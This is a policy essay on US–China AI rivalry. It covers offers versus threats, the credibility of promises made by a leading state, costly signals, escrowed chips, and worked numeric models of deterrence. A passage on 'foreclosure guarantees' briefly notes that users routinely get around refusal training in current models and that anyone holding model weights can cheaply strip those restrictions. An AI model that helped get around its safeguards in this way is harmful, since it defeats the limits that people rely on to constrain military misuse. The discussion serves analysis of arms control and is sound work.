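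Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear nonproliferation system, in which governments that gave up nuclear weapons received help with peaceful nuclear technology. The comparison is less encouraging for China than he suggests, because he would be asking China to accept the kind of bargain that India, Pakistan and Israel refused. Those three had dangerous neighbors and never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. Many of the governments that gave up the option of nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed protector or no nuclear-armed enemy. China did not have to give up its own weapons, because the treaty recognized it as one of five nuclear-armed states.

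Aschenbrenner would make the offer when China had the least hope of winning. That timing is also awkward, because he expects superintelligence to be able to destroy even a nuclear arsenal, so China would be most afraid at that point. A promise of noninterference would have to overcome that fear almost by itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, restrict its adversaries' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they would do better to stop competing and take the same bargain.

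Amodei explicitly links threat and offer in his plan, describing superiority as the stick and the benefits as the carrot. But he also wants the coalition to promote democracy, so China's Communist Party might conclude that accepting the benefits would mean giving up power. Economic growth would be poor compensation for that. The coalition could make its offer more attractive by dropping that aim, but it would lose one of the plan's main purposes.

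The main proposals for limits on both sides come from people who want to restrain AI everywhere, not from those who want to use an American lead. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) starts from the MIRI draft treaty and gives reasons to act early. A model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody could prove to a rival that every copy was gone. A leading state that had already built a dangerous system could therefore offer to stop training new ones, but not to return to the earlier balance.

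Better algorithms create a similar problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Both governments would therefore have to keep lowering any cap on computation or restrict research as well. Aschenbrenner would wait to make an offer until the lead was decisive, but by then the offer that would best ease a rival's fear for its survival might no longer be available.

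### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. VOA quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He says the channel would work only if both governments first required their companies to report such incidents.

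Before the presidents met in Shenzhen that November, Bessent said the aims of the talks included avoiding misunderstandings and sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, he said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also says that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

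Trump announced on November 20 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", despite his opposition to controls on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The governments scheduled their next round of talks for November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026).

There is no public evidence that either government has offered the other a benefit for limiting its AI. Access to chips is the most obvious benefit Washington could offer, but American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Washington tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

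The dialogue could still make a later offer easier. If joint guardrails came to include real restrictions, they would be a small version of limits on both sides. McGuire is less hopeful, and told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA. The trade truce gives both sides a reason to keep talking, but it runs only until January 10, 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

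### Do offers reward threatening behavior?

Many American policymakers have worried that a hostile government will take a reward and continue as before. Other governments may then build something dangerous to be rewarded for stopping. North Korea's uranium program is some evidence for this worry.

Offering to pay China to stop seems unlikely to encourage it to develop AI, because it already has strong economic and military reasons to do so. Smaller countries could be more tempted, since a government with no real prospect of reaching the frontier might build a large data center mainly to be paid to give it up. Paying in stages, as inspectors confirm compliance, would limit how much a country could collect while cheating. Limits on both sides are harder to exploit, because the rival gets no money and loses the benefit of the other side's restraint if it breaks the deal.

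Some resistance to offers has more to do with pride. Baldwin recalls that after North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, it was unthinkable that President Johnson would offer to buy it back. Baldwin observed that people regard fighting as honorable and buying one's way out of a fight as dishonorable. Such pride can make an offer politically damaging, and Kennedy's secrecy over the Jupiter missiles shows one way to limit the damage. Secrecy is less practical for AI because a secret deal would be hard to combine with inspections.

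### When is withholding a benefit a threat?

If AI produced cures for common cancers and a leading state shared them only with governments that gave up their AI programs, that state would appear to be threatening patients in countries that kept theirs. Calling the cures an "offer" might then only disguise the coercion.

For Baldwin, a reward improves the target's position compared with what it expected beforehand, and a punishment worsens it. Telling workers they'll get no bonus unless they work hard is a threat the day before they expect their usual Christmas bonus, but not the day after. On this view, offering China a cure it had no reason to expect offers a reward. Cutting off a cure that Chinese hospitals already used would be a punishment, so a benefit shared today can become a means of coercion later.

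The two sides can see the same restriction on chips differently. Washington regards advanced chips as its own to sell or withhold. When the November rules restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, China's foreign ministry called the rules a typical case of economic coercion, CNN reports. By Baldwin's test, the ministry has a reasonable case about the rented chips, because Chinese companies lost something they already had. It would have a weaker case about chips that Washington had never let them use.

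Expectations may not be enough to decide whether a proposal is morally a threat or an offer. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. The slave expected the beating, so the proposal is an offer by Baldwin's test, but it is a threat when measured against how the owner ought to behave. Likewise, people who think every country has a right to life-saving medicine will see a conditional cure as coercion, even if nobody expected to receive it.

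A leading state could avoid much of this objection by giving essential medicines to everyone and attaching conditions only to other benefits, such as access to its best models. That would probably make its promises more welcome in Beijing, but it would leave the state with less to offer in exchange for a halt.

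## Could the leading state's promises be believed?

In the invented example, the leading state had to offer a benefit worth more than 62.5 to get its rival to dismantle its AI program. That figure assumed the rival was certain to receive the benefit. If the rival thinks the leading state will deliver with probability *t*, and will otherwise deliver nothing, the offer must be worth more than

62.5/*t*.

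If the rival thinks the promise has an even chance of being kept, the promised goods would have to be worth 125 to it. At a one-in-four chance, they would have to be worth 250, two and a half times what the rival would lose in a nuclear war. Chips and medicines are unlikely to be worth that much to any government, so the leading state can't make up for a very doubtful promise by offering more.

Some benefits require little trust from the rival. The leading state could hand over chips first and bear the risk that the rival would keep them without complying. It can't deliver protection from attack in advance, because that means not attacking for years afterward. A broken promise of protection would also leave the rival worse off than no promise, because the rival would already have weakened itself. In the earlier case of a modest demand, the promise would have to lower the rival's estimate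 of the chance of domination from 40 percent to below about 9 percent, while the leading state's threats pushed that estimate up.

### Why a promise may not outlast the lead

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convincingly promise not to "trample" its rivals, that is, not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking before the American lead becomes decisive. A rival that had given up its AI program under pressure would need the same promise even more.

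One difficulty has been called the *power shift problem*. A government has reason to keep its word if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, but powerful AI could change both the losses and the gains. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt the United States today, yet might be trivial to a country whose AI had multiplied its economy. Sanctions and a bad reputation matter to a country that needs trading partners and allies, and a dominant country might need neither. Washington's present conduct is also a poor guide to how it would behave once other powers could no longer restrain it.

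The *type shift problem* is that a government's intentions can change. Elections can bring in leaders who reverse their predecessors' commitments, as when Trump abandoned the Iran agreement three years after Obama concluded it. Leaders may also come to want domination as it becomes easier to get. No American president has held that much power, so Beijing has no record of how one would use it and may assume the worst.

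Private companies are building America's most advanced AI, so it is less clear what a promise from Washington would cover. Patell and Guest answer that the government buys military AI from these companies and may become more closely involved with them. Beijing may also assume a close connection whether or not one exists. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller raises the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control very advanced AI developed by an American laboratory. They would then want assurances from the laboratory too.

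### Costs that back a promise

A *costly signal* is an action whose cost makes a message more believable than words alone. The political scientist Kai Quek distinguished four kinds by when the cost falls and whether later behavior affects it, and Patell and Guest apply them to AI. *Tying hands* creates a penalty that a government suffers only if it breaks its word. A *sunk cost* falls immediately, and the government never recovers it. An *installment cost* falls later, often at regular intervals, however the government behaves. A *reducible cost* falls immediately, but the government recovers it by keeping its word.

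They also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it impossible or nearly impossible for the leading state to trample its rival. The table includes an AI example of each mechanism and an assessment of how well the mechanism would cope with the two problems.

| Mechanism | Example | If the leading state becomes far stronger | If its leaders' intentions change | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
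| Tying hands | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty when using AI | Weak | Weak, unless the penalty is very large | Exists |
| Sunk cost | Money spent on making AI models follow such a rule | Fails | Fails | Exists |
| Installment cost | Yearly spending on the same work | Fails | Fails | Exists |
| Reducible cost | AI chips held in another country | Works if the deposit is valuable enough | Works if the deposit is valuable enough | Mostly exists |
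| Foreclosure guarantee | AI that always refuses to help conquer a country | Works if nobody can get around it | Works if nobody can get around it | Does not exist |

Sunk and installment costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government would pay more than a restrained one. Suppose a preventive attack would do 20 units of damage to the leading state, and dominating the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to convince the rival not to attack. The aggressive government would pay up to 70, because it would both avoid the attack and dominate the rival later. The rival therefore learns nothing from a payment of 20 or less. Spending on obedient AI models is an especially weak signal, since companies and governments want such models anyway.

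Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they penalize trampling itself. In the same example, a penalty above 50 would stop even the aggressive government. The rival still couldn't tell which kind of government it faced, but it wouldn't need to know. The penalty would also restrain whoever held office after an election. A change of intentions is dangerous if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government, or if later leaders want domination more than anyone expected.

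It is hard to find a penalty large enough to make the United States keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if they thought they had gained from it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer care how they treated it. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country that ruled by force would lose the chance to be admired for its prosperity, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

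Congress could make it politically harder for a president to order an attack by taking back some control over the use of force. Presidents have ordered air strikes without its approval, arguing that the operations were too limited to count as war, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A new law would need to cover attacks by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill might not have covered them, because it defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. The law would also need to address covert operations, because existing exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed about them indefinitely.

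The Pentagon could also stop using a special status that limits what Congress hears about its most secret weapons programs, at least for weapons derived from AI. Each of these steps could backfire if Beijing took new rules for such weapons as a sign that the weapons were nearly finished. Congress could also repeal the rules, but it would have to do so publicly, which would give Beijing some warning.

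### Chips as a hostage

A deposit could impose a much larger penalty. The United States would place many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. Money would make a worse deposit because the United States would eventually want it back, and an aggressive government could wait for the repayment before attacking. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could still use them there.

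Chips would probably also become more valuable as AI became more important, which would help with the power shift problem. But a country with far better AI might replace them quickly, and the deposit would matter little if most American chips were still in the United States. Patell and Guest also mention historical artifacts as a possible deposit, since AI can't make more of them, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back.

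The leading state might also recover the chips by force. If it could overpower China, it could presumably capture a data center in a smaller country. The host country could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack on China, so the leading state would have to strike both places at once. That would make cheating harder, though perhaps not much harder for a state with overwhelming power.

Putting chips in escrow would require little new technology, but it would be an extraordinary political concession. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such a limit on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should. A president who refused escrow might still make public promises, but Beijing would have good reason to discount them.

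### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would be better than any penalty if it worked, because the rival would no longer have to guess what American leaders wanted. In the simplest version, a developer would write respect for sovereignty into the document that sets out how its AI should behave, and train the AI to refuse requests that would violate another country's sovereignty. An AI trained this way might, for example, refuse to plan an attack meant to destroy a country's ability to retaliate.

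Nobody knows how to train an AI that reliably refuses prohibited requests. Users often get around the restrictions on current models, and someone with a copy of the model can remove many of them cheaply. The rival would therefore need proof that the models it knew about had these limits, that nobody had since removed them, and that no secret models existed. Even a model with sound limits could help invent something harmless that the armed forces later turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without the limits.

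Making the limits permanent across generations of AI would also be dangerous, because it would deliberately prevent developers from changing an AI's goals, which they may need to do to correct mistakes. Chips that enforce limits on the models they run might solve some of these problems, but their designers think the technology could take several years to develop. The chips also couldn't control what people did with discoveries the AI had already made.

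Some guarantees would apply to weapons instead of AI models. *Active shields*, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, would be weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. One version could fire only after an enemy attack. Its owner would have an incentive to feed it false signs of an attack, and the enemy would have an incentive to hide a real one from it. A rule about location is easier to enforce, because the weapon only has to detect its own position.

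Patell and Guest require active shields to make up a large part of the American arsenal. Beijing would probably also want limits on missile interceptors, since even these purely defensive weapons could weaken its ability to retaliate.

*Automatic degradation* would punish a first strike rather than prevent it. For instance, a switch might cut the power to American military data centers if sensors detected that the United States had attacked. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar rule, under which a complaint would bring back UN sanctions after a set period unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Diplomats can later repair the harm from a mistaken return of sanctions, but a mistaken shutdown of military computers might leave the United States defenseless, and an enemy could try to cause one by faking evidence of an American attack.

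### How much reassurance is enough?

Promises seem more likely to reassure a rival that is unsure what it has to fear. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it to trample others. But a real government might doubt that such an advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get one, or that it would use one that way.

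These doubts multiply. Suppose Chinese leaders see an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, an even chance that the United States will get one. If they think American leaders would use it against China with probability *u*, their overall fear of domination is

*f* = 0.5 × 0.5 × *u* = 0.25*u*.

To bring *f* below about 9 percent, American promises need only convince the rival that *u* is under 37.5 percent. If the rival were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the promises would have to convince it that *u* is under about 9 percent. A few imperfect measures might persuade it of the first figure but almost certainly not the second.

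Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect any American advantage to be temporary, so the promise only has to hold until the rival catches up. This explains well why a rival with a working AI program might stay calm, but the argument is much weaker for one that has given up its program, because compliance makes catching up less likely. If dismantling the program raised the chance of a decisive American advantage in the example from 50 to 90 percent, *u* would have to fall below about 21 percent.

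Preventing an attack also takes less reassurance than winning a concession. In their model, the rival holds back as long as the chance that the United States will trample it is no more than

*c*/*V*,

where *c* is what a preventive attack would cost the rival and *V* is what it would lose if trampled. Suppose an attack carries a one-in-five risk of a nuclear war that would cost the rival 100, so *c* is 20, and being trampled would cost it 80. The rival then tolerates a 25 percent chance of being trampled.

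The model assumes that an attack would end the danger. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the American project, the rival would tolerate a risk of up to 50 percent. Both figures are far above the 9 percent at which it would resist a modest demand. Washington could therefore do enough to prevent a war without persuading Beijing to accept inspectors.

In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests another reason China might not attack, which is that Beijing could be content to let American companies reach artificial general intelligence first, then steal or copy what they learned and put it to better use. A preventive attack would destroy the work China hoped to copy. A government with this strategy would need little reassurance to keep the peace, but it would need its own laboratories and chips to follow the leader, so it would have another reason not to surrender them.

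### Safety that doesn't depend on a promise

Two recent proposals from RAND rely less on trust. Under one of them, Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and Washington would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, so each government would also watch the other's progress closely, keep its own AI from falling decisively behind, and make its society harder to disrupt.

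Resilience is the most important part of the plan. A government could spread out and conceal its data centers, protect its power grid, and train people to keep essential services running after a cyberattack. It would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. Mazarr thinks this is closer to the logic of Cold War deterrence than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first safely. But concealing data centers would make limits on AI harder to verify, so a government that did this might find it harder to accept a cap later.

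Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy relies even less on promises. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. A government could carry out this strategy without an agreement, whereas part of Mazarr's plan requires both governments to make commitments.

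China could adopt the same kind of strategy, and would then depend less on Washington's promises. One possible problem is that Beijing could not easily tell an American program meant to survive an attack from one meant to make an American first strike safe.

Neither plan would let the leading state compel its rival. Both protect a country by leaving it with strong AI, or at least strong defenses against AI, and a country that dismantled its program would have neither. The leading state could still combine resilience with a modest demand. It might accept that China will keep its data centers and missiles, and ask only for a cap on training runs that binds both countries.

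Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest. In that case, each side would have time to adapt, and a broken promise would do limited damage. He acknowledges that governments might act differently if one breakthrough seemed likely to be decisive. Resilience might not be enough then, and the leading state's promises would be hardest to believe.

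### Promising before the lead is large

As its lead grows, the leading state becomes more likely to punish the rival for refusing, but also more likely to betray it by punishing it after it complies. Under the earlier inequality for assurance, the rival complies only if its loss from complying is less than (*m* − *q*)*H*, where *m* and *q* are the chances of punishment after refusal and after compliance, and *H* is the harm from punishment. If *H* is 100 and the rival would lose 30 by accepting a cap on training runs, it complies only if *m* exceeds *q* by more than 0.3.

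| American lead | *m* | *q* | (*m* − *q*)*H* | Does the rival accept the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.05 | 25 | No |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40 | Yes |
| Overwhelming | 0.95 | 0.80 | 15 | No |

With these numbers, the leading state does best with a moderate lead. Other guesses could change which size of lead is best, or make the rival refuse however large the lead is. Still, the example shows why waiting for the greatest possible advantage, as Aschenbrenner recommends, may be a mistake.

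An early promise has some advantages. The rival can still hurt the leading state, so it can insist on more than words, and other countries' opinions still matter in Washington. There is also time to pass laws, arrange a deposit of chips and develop ways to verify what AI models can do. But the promise has to bind a government that later becomes much more powerful, and a speech alone probably won't do that. Acting early helps mainly if the two governments use the time to build arrangements that would be hard to undo.

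Patell and Guest leave open whether two countries could make stronger commitments together than one could alone. An agreement might be easier to reach while neither country knows which will end up ahead, because each would want firm limits on the eventual winner. Officials in Washington may already feel little of that uncertainty. According to Mazarr, they assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there.
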